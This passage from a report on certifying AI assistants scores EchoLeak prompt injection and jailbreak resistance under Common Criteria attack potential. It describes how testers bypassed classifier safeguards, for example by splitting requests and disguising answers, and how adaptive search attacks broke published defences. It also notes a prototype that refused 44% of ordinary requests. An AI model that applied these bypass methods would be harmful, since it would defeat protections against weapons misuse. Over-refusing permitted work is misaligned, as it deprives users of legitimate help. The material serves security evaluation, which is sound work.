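With 10 points, the flaw would be a residual vulnerability at AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, so the assistant would pass at those levels even though an attacker could get confidential data out of a company with one email. The assistant would fail at AVA_VAN.3 and above.

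The verdict at the two lower levels depends on how many days Aim Labs' work took, which the public record doesn't show. The published timeline establishes that Aim Labs had a working demonstration in January 2025, but not how long it took to produce. If it took two weeks or less, the total is 8, which is Basic, and the assistant fails at every level. The methodology tells evaluators to use the worst case when they estimate time. For the product, that is a fast attacker, which favours the lower score.

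The table has no factor for how many organizations an attack could affect, and EchoLeak could have affected many. Reddy and Gujral report that over 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024. All of them used the same service, so the method could have worked against any of them until Microsoft fixed the flaw for everyone. A separate rule for transferable attacks might correct this omission.

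### Effort and severity

Software companies mostly rate vulnerabilities by severity. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each one a score up to 10, based on how easily an attacker can exploit it and how much harm that could cause. The GCVE (2025) database entry for EchoLeak lists two scores, 9.3 (Critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (High) from the US National Vulnerability Database.

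Both scorers consider the flaw reachable over a network and not complex to exploit, with no account and no action by the victim required. The formula turns these four judgements into an exploitability score of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.9, the highest possible. The US database adds 3.6 points for harm, for a total of 7.5. Microsoft adds 4.7, because it also saw a small effect on data integrity and judged that the flaw crossed from one security domain into another. The formula adds 8% for such a crossing, which raises Microsoft's total from 8.6 to 9.3. The two organisations therefore disagree partly about where the system's boundary lies, which anyone writing a security target would also have to decide.

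Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced a separate scheme for rating vulnerabilities in AI products. In the current version, Microsoft rates a prompt injection as Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions in that user's name, without any action by the user. If the user has to click something, the rating is Important. Attacks that only influence an answer form a separate group. Microsoft also considers ease of exploitation, but the outcome determines the category.

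Attack potential can rank the same attacks in the opposite order from Microsoft's severity scheme, because its point table has no factor for the victim's cooperation. The Aim Labs researchers had a version that needed a click before they found the one that didn't. If the click version had taken them two weeks, it would score 8 points and the zero-click version 10. The click version would then make the product fail at every level, while the zero-click version would be residual at the lower two. Microsoft's scheme rates the click version one grade lower than the zero-click version.

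Some certifiers would like to derive one rating from the other. *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification* (Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro, 2026) compared CVSS scores with attack potential for 20 vulnerabilities that one evaluator at Italy's national cybersecurity agency had scored. It tested two formulas for predicting attack potential from the CVSS exploitability score, and each put 12 of the 20 vulnerabilities in the correct attack-potential band. For EchoLeak's exploitability score of 3.9, one formula gives about 6 points and the other gives 0, both in the Basic band, compared with 10 points in the illustration above.

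Much of the difference comes from what each score includes. Malacario and colleagues assume a published vulnerability, so they count the time to find it as zero. CVSS likewise describes the conditions for exploiting the flaw, whereas the general table also counts the work of discovering it. Malacario and colleagues also point out that attack potential leaves out impact and treats it as the maximum in every case, so leaking a lunch menu scores the same as leaking a merger plan if both violate the security target.

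The GCVE record also has a third rating, from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which marked EchoLeak as automatable, with no known exploitation and total technical impact. "Automatable" comes closer than anything in the Common Criteria table to describing an attack that a program could repeat against thousands of companies. The record's automated forecast still puts the probability of exploitation at 7%, although Microsoft repaired the service long ago.

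A developer could use severity to choose the level of evaluation and attack potential to determine the verdict. Under the Common Criteria, whoever writes a security target should already consider the threats and the value of the assets before choosing a level. AVA_VAN.2 would be hard to justify for an assistant that reads strangers' emails and confidential files, because with the illustrative score, EchoLeak would not count as a failure at that level.

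## Jailbreaks: the hours of expert work needed to defeat an assistant's safeguards

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the assistant's user. Developers worry most about users who want help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testers increasingly describe the strength of safeguards by how many hours skilled people had to work to get past them. The best documented case is Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters that Anthropic built around Claude and then paid outsiders to attack.

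### How the classifiers work

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. Anthropic's web post on the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of a list that permits recipes for mustard and forbids recipes for mustard gas. A language model without safety training writes both permitted and restricted questions and answers. The team then translates and paraphrases them, and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. It trains two classifiers, both language models, on this text and a pool of harmless queries.

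The input classifier examines the user's prompt. The output classifier examines the answer while the model writes it, because users see the text as it appears. After each token, this classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold stops more jailbreaks but also more harmless answers.

Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from paid attackers to measure what each safeguard contributed. With only Claude's safety training, 14% of the prompts produced harmful answers. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

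### The invited bug bounty

Sharma and colleagues ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, through HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics, experienced testers and newcomers, and estimate that 183 actively took part. Over two months, the participants tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about weapons. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it covered, and the programme paid out $95,000 in total.

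The team judged success against a model without safeguards. For each question, it collected that model's answers and listed the key information in them. An answer counted as jailbroken if it earned at least half the points that the unprotected model earned on average. Participants received a description of the system's architecture and, for most of the programme, could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed. Real attackers would rarely get such help, since someone without expertise can't easily tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

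None of the 113 reports had answers to all ten questions, though nine had answers to more than six. When the team required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report had more than five answers, and no participant had more than six across all their reports. Most of the highest-scoring reports had exploited the marking scheme, through questions that sounded harmless or answers so long that some of the listed information turned up in them.

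Willison was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, because a method that worked on only some questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues argue that novices need reliable answers at almost every step of making a weapon. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. For a process with ten independent steps, the chance of detailed answers at every step would be 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. Willison's objection still holds for an attacker who needs help with only two of those steps. A security target could cover both cases by stating how many questions an attacker may get answered.

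The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a usable product. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations they sampled, and compute use by 23.7%. According to Anthropic, this version lowered the success rate of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test. However, the bounty participants had attacked only the prototype. In a Common Criteria evaluation, the classifier thresholds would have to be part of the tested configuration.

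### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could attack a demonstration version that withheld information about chemical weapons. The challenge had eight questions. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and roughly 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four methods to be a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline, because the participant had to supply parts of the last answer and change the method significantly for some other questions. The remaining two did not meet its criteria. The four winners received $55,000 in total.

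Anthropic points out two conditions that helped the participants. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer contained enough detail, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. The company also left its classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could update them and investigate users who kept triggering them.

The grader made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic found that regrading would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. That is a small error for a contest, but in a certification one wrongly graded answer could change the verdict. A laboratory would need human experts to check every answer near the threshold.

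### The successor system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two classes of attack that got past paired input and output classifiers. Some attackers split up the request so that the input classifier didn't detect it. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless when the output classifier checked it without the question. These attacks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. The team expects attackers to find versions that reduce the model's capability less.

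In response, the team replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the answer together with the question. This classifier needed more compute, so the team added a lighter check that examines all traffic and passes on only suspicious conversations. In the final version, this check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes as it writes. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

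The table shows the bounty test results for each design. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. A universal jailbreak gets all eight answered this way.

| Design | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Cost of the safeguard | Refusals in normal use |
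|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The people who found the four universal jailbreaks of the paired classifiers reported taking 27 hours on average. The universal jailbreak of the single classifier took 100 hours. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and the only high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

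The differences in cost are large and convincing, but the evidence for differences in robustness rests on very few findings. If the final version were as weak as the paired classifiers, testers sending 198,000 queries would find 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time. If it were as weak as the earlier two-classifier cascade, they would find one or none almost half the time. Both calculations treat the findings as independent, which is only roughly true. The team also changed the questions and payment rules between some tests.

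The cascade shows that a zero in the table doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for it in 569,000 queries, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Expert time as a measure

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures safeguards by how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. The specialists work with AI companies and pose as attackers. To count, a jailbreak must reliably extract forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. In December 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* stated that its specialists had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested.

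The institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. For the older one, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. For the newer one, the testers had to develop a new jailbreak, which took over 7 hours of expert work. The UK government presented this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations.

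UK AISI doesn't name the two systems, and it reports that even very recent releases differ widely in how well they resist attack, so some of the 40-fold difference may reflect how much each company invested in safeguards. The difficulty also depends on the topic. Davies (2025) says in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, so using either figure for both topics would be wrong by a factor of 30. Models whose weights anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break, according to a summary of the talk. Their users can switch off the surrounding filters, and the developer can't repair copies already in circulation.

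More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public contest, UK AISI found that general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. It attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into them.

The newest evidence is harder to express in hours of expert work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reported that the company had used over 700,000 hours of graphics processor time, about 80 years on one processor, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI also reproduces each jailbreak that outsiders report, blocks it and tests again. According to Penligent, a security vendor that summarised the card, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking assistance in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. These did not seem to reduce the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks.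 OpenAI blocked the reported attacks, but UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's set of hacking-related jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of the previous family. The company also checks Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods. These results show that known attacks work less often, but they can't be converted into the time an expert would need to find a new one, which the attack potential score requires.

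### Whether the hours are comparable

The published hours measure different things. UK AISI's figures count the work of professional specialists, who probably bring techniques from earlier tests. The 7 hours don't include the time they spent learning those techniques. The average discovery time in the Anthropic bounties includes only people who succeeded, so it leaves out anyone who worked for 100 hours and found nothing.

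Conditions also differed. Participants in the public challenge had access to a grader, whereas bounty participants got feedback after submitting a report. Anthropic counted a jailbreak as successful if the answers had half the detail of an unprotected model's, while UK AISI requires nearly the same accuracy. UK AISI also notes that a model's compliance doesn't show whether the information is correct or usable by a novice, and it expects a novice to need far longer than its experts. The hours are therefore most useful for comparing systems that the same team attacked with the same questions and the same information about the defence.

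A developer reporting hours to an evaluator could state who the testers were, what they knew about the safeguards and how much access they had. Including the hours spent by testers who failed would also help. If ten experts each spent 40 hours and one succeeded after 30, reporting all of this would be much more informative than reporting only the 30 hours.

### Rating a universal jailbreak

The following ratings are illustrative and do not come from a laboratory. They apply the general Common Criteria table to one expert who finds a universal jailbreak using public information and an ordinary account. Under the hypothetical security target, no user can get detailed answers to a fixed list of weapons questions.

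| Factor | Found in seven hours | Found in three months |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | A day or less, 0 | Up to three months, 10 |
| Expertise | Expert, 6 | Expert, 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public, 0 | Public, 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited, 0 | Unlimited, 0 |
| Equipment | Standard, 0 | Standard, 0 |
| Total | 6, Basic | 16, Moderate |

With 6 points, the assistant fails at every level. With 16, it passes up to AVA_VAN.3 and fails at AVA_VAN.4 and 5.

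The 10-minute jailbreak also scores 0 for time, because the table's shortest time step is a day. If applying a public method requires only a proficient person, the attack's total is 3. A 40-fold increase in expert time thus adds 3 points, all for expertise, and the attack stays in the lowest band. Under the assumptions in the table, an expert would have to work for more than two weeks before the attack left the Basic band, and more than two months before it reached Moderate. Only an attack that took more than six months would score 25, the total a product needs to pass at AVA_VAN.5.

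The 100-hour jailbreak of the single classifier falls close to the two-week boundary. At eight hours a day, 100 hours is twelve and a half days of work. An expert who works weekends finishes within two weeks, so the attack scores 2 + 6 = 8. An expert who takes weekends off needs more than two weeks, so the attack scores 4 + 6 = 10 and the assistant passes at the two lowest levels. Evaluators would need a rule for converting working hours into elapsed time.

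Adding up many people's hours can also exaggerate the difficulty of an attack. The first bounty took an estimated 4,720 hours, which is more than two years of full-time work for one person. Entered as elapsed time, those hours would score 19 points, or 25 with the 6 points for expertise. But they were spread across 183 people, who worked an average of 26 hours each. The public challenge took 3,700 hours, or nearly two years for one person, yet a participant found a universal jailbreak within the week. That attack scores 1 for time and 7 in total, if the finder counts as an expert.

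If the provider monitors use and bans accounts that keep triggering its classifiers, an attacker no longer has unlimited access. An evaluator could then rate an attack that requires three months of access as "difficult", which adds 10 points and raises the total from 16 to 26. The evaluation would have to confirm that the bans work and that an attacker can't open another account. A published jailbreak would score 0 until the provider blocked it, since a layman can copy the text in minutes.

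### What a bug bounty adds to a contracted test

In a contracted test, the client knows who the testers are, which documents they had and how long they worked. If two experts fail after three months, the evaluator can state how much effort the product withstood. A bounty gives a rougher figure. Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants in theirs spent a total of between 3,242 and 7,417 hours, but cautioned that they may have overstated their time.

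A bounty brings in many people with different habits, who may attack parts of the system that a contracted team wouldn't think to test. One report in the first bounty looked like a universal jailbreak until the team traced it to a programming error. The error let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A laboratory that tested only the classifier would have missed this error, which a user could have exploited.

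Bounties also give some indication of a jailbreak's price. An offer of up to $15,000 did not produce a universal jailbreak of the prototype in two months. In the public challenge, a participant won the $20,000 prize for a universal jailbreak within five days of the prize's announcement. The two systems differed, so the prices aren't directly comparable, but neither sum would deter a well-funded group. Payments averaged about $20 per estimated hour in the first bounty and $15 in the challenge. Highly skilled testers can probably earn more elsewhere, and criminals who could use a jailbreak have little reason to hand it over.

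Payment rules influence what participants look for. Sharma and colleagues note that their participants were paid as soon as they reached half the detail, so they had no incentive to develop stronger attacks. A contracted team can be told to keep going. According to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026), OpenAI's 2026 bounty for GPT-5.5 offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got answers to all five biology questions, and smaller sums for partial successes. That partly meets Willison's objection. But the bounty covered only the Codex Desktop application, so it provided no evidence about the model in ChatGPT or other companies' products.

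For certification, it would make sense to run the bounty first, so that the laboratory can reproduce, adapt and rate the submitted attacks. The laboratory should still make its own attempt if nobody wins the bounty, as the experts who broke the cascade showed.

### Whether blocked output is a security claim

Whether any of these scores could lead to a verdict depends on whether a jailbreak is a security failure, which the points can't settle. Security requirements usually protect something that belongs to the product's owner or users, such as documents or passwords. A jailbreak needn't expose anybody's data. The model may only restate facts from textbooks, and any harm falls on people who have no connection with the product. There is also no clear line between permitted and forbidden answers. Sharma and colleagues found that their grader had difficulty distinguishing harmless background knowledge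 from information that would really help an attacker. On this view, a jailbreak reveals poor content moderation, and an evaluator who certified resistance to it would be certifying a judgement about which answers are harmful, for example in chemistry.

The argument for treating the hours of expert work as a security claim starts with why the developer built the safeguard. Anthropic links the classifiers to its decisions about whether it can safely release more capable models. If a release depends on the safeguard, someone independent should test it. The rules of the bounties also show that a developer can make the claim precise enough to test by specifying a list of questions, an unprotected model for comparison and a threshold.

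Access control provides a stronger reason. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive hacking and biology capabilities of its GPT-5.6 models for defenders it trusts. A jailbreak that gives an ordinary user those capabilities bypasses an access rule, just as the flaw in the document server did when it gave users files that nobody had shared with them. The attacker gains the use of a capability instead of a file, but the developer has decided who may have it, and the evaluator can check whether the product enforces that decision.

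The access-control argument seems sound for narrow, high-stakes categories where the developer has written down the restriction. It doesn't extend to a general promise that an assistant is harmless, because an evaluator would have no agreed way to decide which answers break that promise. The security target could name the restricted category, require the product to withhold detailed answers to a stated share of the laboratory's secret questions, and set a maximum refusal rate for harmless requests. Keeping the questions secret would prevent the developer from tuning the filters to the test. The refusal limit would rule out a product like the first prototype, which was hard to jailbreak partly because it refused nearly half of all requests.

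## Twelve published defences tested by attackers who adapted to them

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested twelve published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Most of the twelve had attack success rates close to zero in their original tests. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

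### What the defences do

Three of the defences add wording to the model's prompt, and three train the model on examples of attacks. Four use a separate classifier to filter what goes into or comes out of the model. The last two rely on a check that is supposedly hidden from the attacker. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the model doesn't repeat the word. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON treats the outside text as the cause.

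| Defence | Method | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt tuned against known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on attacks | 96% |
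| Protect AI | Filter | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Hidden check | 89% |

RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks, and the others defend against prompt injection. The table gives the result with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the seven defences that the team combined with several models.

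MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a success rate of 2% for attacks, and Data Sentinel's had reported that it missed almost none. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure where they could, so the percentages come from different tasks and can't be used to rank the defences. They checked the successful attacks by hand because automatic scoring can be fooled.

The study left out designs such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text. In most of the test scenarios an injected instruction could not have changed that plan, so the attack would certainly have failed. Nasr and colleagues add that these designs suit only some tasks and make an agent noticeably less useful. The results are evidence against defences that depend on a model or classifier recognising an attack, but they provide little evidence about designs that limit what a fooled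 model can do.

Researchers had already seen the same pattern with image classifiers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of nine defences from one conference relied on hiding the signals that attack programs follow. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen defences they examined, although nearly all the developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves.

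### Programs and people as attackers

Nasr and colleagues attacked the defences with three kinds of program and a public contest. One program needs access to the target model's internal calculations, and the team used it only against RPO. Another is a language model that proposes an attack, receives the result and a score, and tries again. Training then reinforces the attacks that scored well. The team gave this attacking model the section of each paper that described the defence.

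The third program keeps a pool of attack texts. At each step, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites some of them based on earlier results, and another model scores the new versions from 1 to 10. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario. Each scenario pairs an ordinary office task, such as looking up who is attending a meeting, with an action the attacker wants the agent to take.

More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges, and they defeated every one. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions after each submission, but nobody told them that a defence might be in place.

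In the 29 scenarios that both human attackers and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the program succeeded in 69%. Only three participants tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. The comparison somewhat favours the humans as a group, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the program ran only once. Nasr and colleagues expect that repeated runs would have raised its score.

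### A fixed test: the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons, a non-profit that develops shared AI benchmarks, tests every system with the same attacks. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark. The tester sends a system 1,200 prompts from twelve categories of harm, such as violent crime and privacy. A program then rewrites each prompt with a range of publicly known jailbreak techniques, including role-play and encoding, and the tester sends those versions too. An AI judge marks every answer as acceptable or not. The main result, the "Resilience Gap", is the drop in the share of acceptable answers from the plain prompts to the rewritten ones.

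Goel and colleagues tested 39 text systems, all with openly available weights, and published the results without naming the systems. Under attack, the average share of acceptable answers fell from 79.9% to 60.1%. Every system did worse, and 35 dropped at least one grade on a five-grade scale.

The benchmark is repeatable because the prompts, the rewriting, the judge and the grading scale stay the same, and this is an advantage for a certification scheme. Two laboratories testing the same system should get similar results, and a developer can see whether a new version is better than the last.

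The judge is the weakest part. On 921 answers that the team had labelled, it passed 17.1% of the unacceptable answers and rejected 29.7% of the acceptable ones. At those error rates, a system that gave unacceptable answers 19% of the time would appear to do so about 40% of the time, roughly the average the benchmark found under attack. The error rates must be different for the plain prompts, because at the same rates the judge would have rejected at least 29.7% of all answers, and it rejected only 20%. Without separate error rates for plain prompts and attacks, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the judge. MLCommons considers the error rates unsuitable for high-stakes decisions.

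The score also depends on which attacks the benchmark includes, since each technique counts equally. If it used 20 techniques, a system that completely resisted 19 but always failed against the other would score 95%, yet an attacker who knew about the weakness would succeed every time. Goel and colleagues state that the benchmark doesn't assess risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

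MLCommons describes version 0.7 as a method, not a new benchmark. It sorts attacks by how they manipulate the model and assigns each to exactly one category. Test designers can then show an auditor which kinds of attack they covered, and others can regenerate the same prompts. This addresses the problem that organisations now test different, often unstated, sets of attacks. Version 0.7 still covers only documented single-message attacks. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco report, tested 15 commercial models with both single messages and longer conversations, and the two tests ranked the models differently.

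### What known attacks cannot show

The study of the twelve defences directly compares a fixed attack with an adaptive one. The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, with and without added defences. The fixed attack is the standard text supplied with AgentDojo, the benchmark that provided the office tasks.

| Added defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the search | Median queries to first success |
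|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 76% | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| PIGuard | 54% | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| MELON | 66% | 0% | 71% | 110 |

The fixed attack failed even against the unprotected model, so a developer who added any of these defences and repeated the test would see a perfect score and might wrongly credit the defence.

Spotlighting and PIGuard made the search less successful on this model, but PIGuard also made the agent much less useful. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would overcome the remaining resistance, but they didn't test this. The median covers only the scenarios in which the search succeeded, so it understates the effort needed for the harder ones.

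### What 1,000 failed attempts prove

Suppose a laboratory attacks a product 1,000 times and fails every time. If each attempt had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the probability of 1,000 failures would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% at p = 0.3%. Any higher p would make 1,000 failures even less likely, so the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is at most about 0.3%. For other numbers of attempts, 3 divided by the number of attempts is a good approximation of this upper limit.

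The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't rule out 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker's chance of at least one success rises quickly with the number of attempts.

| Attacker's attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 95% |

A test in which every attack fails is therefore reassuring only about attackers who make far fewer attempts than the laboratory did. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 1% chance of succeeding, the laboratory would need about 300,000 failed attempts. A program might be able to make that many, but a person who needed one minute per attempt would take 5,000 hours.

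Even these figures can mislead, because attackers learn from failure and their attempts are therefore not independent. Against Data Sentinel, the trained attacker in the study by Nasr and colleagues made no progress at first, then found a few inputs that partly worked and quickly refined them into a successful attack. Its chance of success per attempt kept rising, so an evaluator who stopped early would have reported no successful attacks.

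Attempts by the same tester also tend to fail together. Half of the search's successes against the unprotected GPT-5 Mini came within 58 queries, so it had succeeded in about 37.5% of the scenarios by then. If every query had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.8%, and the search would have succeeded in over 99% of the scenarios within 800 queries. It actually failed in 25% of them. Later queries were evidently much less likely to succeed than early ones, and Nasr and colleagues report that the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

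Success rates from the contest have a different problem, because they partly depend on who took part. Between 0.0% and 2.4% of submissions against MELON succeeded, depending on the model, although participants defeated every challenge. With PromptGuard added to Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. The filter seems unlikely to have made the model easier to attack. Probably either different people attacked the two versions, or participants learned from one before trying the other.

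### A test method for a laboratory

A laboratory could start with a fixed set of known attacks, since a product that fails those needs no further testing. If the product passes, the laboratory would have to write attacks specifically for it. Tramèr and colleagues read each defence's paper and source code, wrote down why the defence might fail, and attacked its most important components, beginning with the simplest attack that could work. After each failed attack, they revised their idea of why the defence might fail. Evaluators already work in much this way when they search design documents for potential vulnerabilities.

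Testers should know exactly how the defence works. The search attack got past MELON on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in 76% of scenarios without this knowledge and in 95% with it. Outsiders may not know as much, but the score can account for that by giving more points to attacks that need inside knowledge. MELON's design is public, so needing to know it would add no points.

The budget should be fixed before testing begins and should cover people, hours, queries and computing power. It could be based on the level the developer claims. Under the thresholds worked out for jailbreaks, a lone expert would have to fail for two weeks to support a claim of AVA_VAN.1 and for six months to support AVA_VAN.5. A one-week test with no successful attack supports neither claim unless the laboratory can justify extrapolating from it.

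Extrapolating from a search that has stopped making progress is risky. In the 29 shared scenarios, the program levelled off at 69% because of its own limits rather than the product's, since people had succeeded in all of them. Such a plateau may therefore not be the kind of measurement that ENISA requires before a smartcard laboratory extrapolates.

A stopping rule should therefore require testers to try more than one attack method. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a report from the European standards organisation, says that testers can decide when to stop by using adequacy criteria, which measure how thorough a test has been. Several of these criteria count how much of a neural network the test inputs activate. Such counts may help find malfunctions, but a thousand weak attacks could activate most of a network without coming close to a jailbreak.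 For adaptive attacks, it would make more sense to switch methods when one stops making progress, and to finish only when every planned method has used its share of the budget.

The laboratory shouldn't always stop at the first successful attack. If that attack scores low enough for the product to fail, the verdict is settled. If it is only a residual vulnerability at the claimed level, the product still passes, and the laboratory has to keep looking for an attack with a lower score.

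The report should show how attackers' success varies with effort. For each type of attacker, it could give the share of scenarios defeated after 10, 100 and 1,000 queries, along with the hours and money spent. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, uses a related measure. It ranks four leading models by the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A cost in dollars is easier to compare across products than a success rate, although it will fall as attackers get better tools. The same chart could include expert hours, which testers use to measure the effort a jailbreak takes.

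The study of the twelve defences is a poor model for Common Criteria scoring, because the score depends on how hard a defence is to break. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was, so they assumed attackers with large computing resources. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours.

### Cost, skills and agreement between laboratories

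The MLCommons benchmark has a predictable workload. With at least 19 techniques and 1,200 prompts, it requires about 24,000 answers, which the judge marks automatically. The search attack used 80 scenarios, so testing one model with one defence could take up to 64,000 agent runs, each with several steps. It often took far fewer because the attack broke weak products within a few dozen queries, so resistant products take the most runs to test. The contest's prizes came to $500 per challenge, not counting the platform, the organisers' time or the people who settled disputes when the automatic scoring failed.

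The main cost is probably skilled staff. Tramèr and colleagues found that developers often reused an attack that had worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. They attributed this partly to papers that present only the final attack and omit how researchers found it and what failed along the way. A laboratory would need people who can read a defence and guess where it breaks, build and train attack programs, write persuasive or deceptive text, and design the scoring. Against StruQ, the trained attacker learned to get high scores by repeating a phrase many times, which showed nothing about the defence.

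Two laboratories with equal budgets could still reach different verdicts. If the report states how often a successful attack works, a second evaluator can repeat it, as the Common Methodology requires, but might not have found it independently.

A certification body could measure how much laboratories differ by sending each one the same product, with weaknesses the body already knows about, and comparing what they find and how long they take. It could also set a common minimum of fixed attacks, a search program and expert hours, which each laboratory would then exceed with its own ideas. Sharing failed approaches between laboratories would also help, but these would have to stay confidential while the product was in use.

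### AI systems that do the attacker's work

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need careful tuning to the defence. By 2025, language models could do part of that tuning. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker that received a description of each defence and adapted to it over repeated attempts. Their separate search program did better than two of the three people who tried every shared scenario.

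*Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, presents a test of 21 scenarios in which a language model attacks an agent autonomously, reads its answers and changes its approach from round to round. The success rate was 0 to 1% when only the attacker's first message was counted. A test that stops there provides little evidence about how an agent would fare against an attacker that keeps going. Developers already use automated attackers on a large scale, as in OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks, mentioned earlier.

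Automated attackers still have limits. The search failed in 31% of the scenarios that people solved. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy in its output, only combinations and variations of known ones. People had written its instructions, chosen the scoring and checked the results. However, the search used a commercial model from 2025, and a stronger model in the same program would probably do better.

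Laboratories can use a search program to raise the minimum standard of testing cheaply, running it for as long as the budget allows. Attackers can run one too, which makes it harder to say how much expertise an attack requires. Nasr and colleagues also warn developers against treating such programs as a target. If every laboratory used the same published program, developers could tune their products to resist it, and it would become another fixed test.

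## Proposed standards and scores for attacks on AI systems

A laboratory that has broken a product must also rate the attack, but the general Common Criteria table is poorly suited to many attacks on AI, as the illustrative scores above show. Some groups want to adapt the Common Criteria, while others have devised scores that help an organisation decide which attacks to deal with first.

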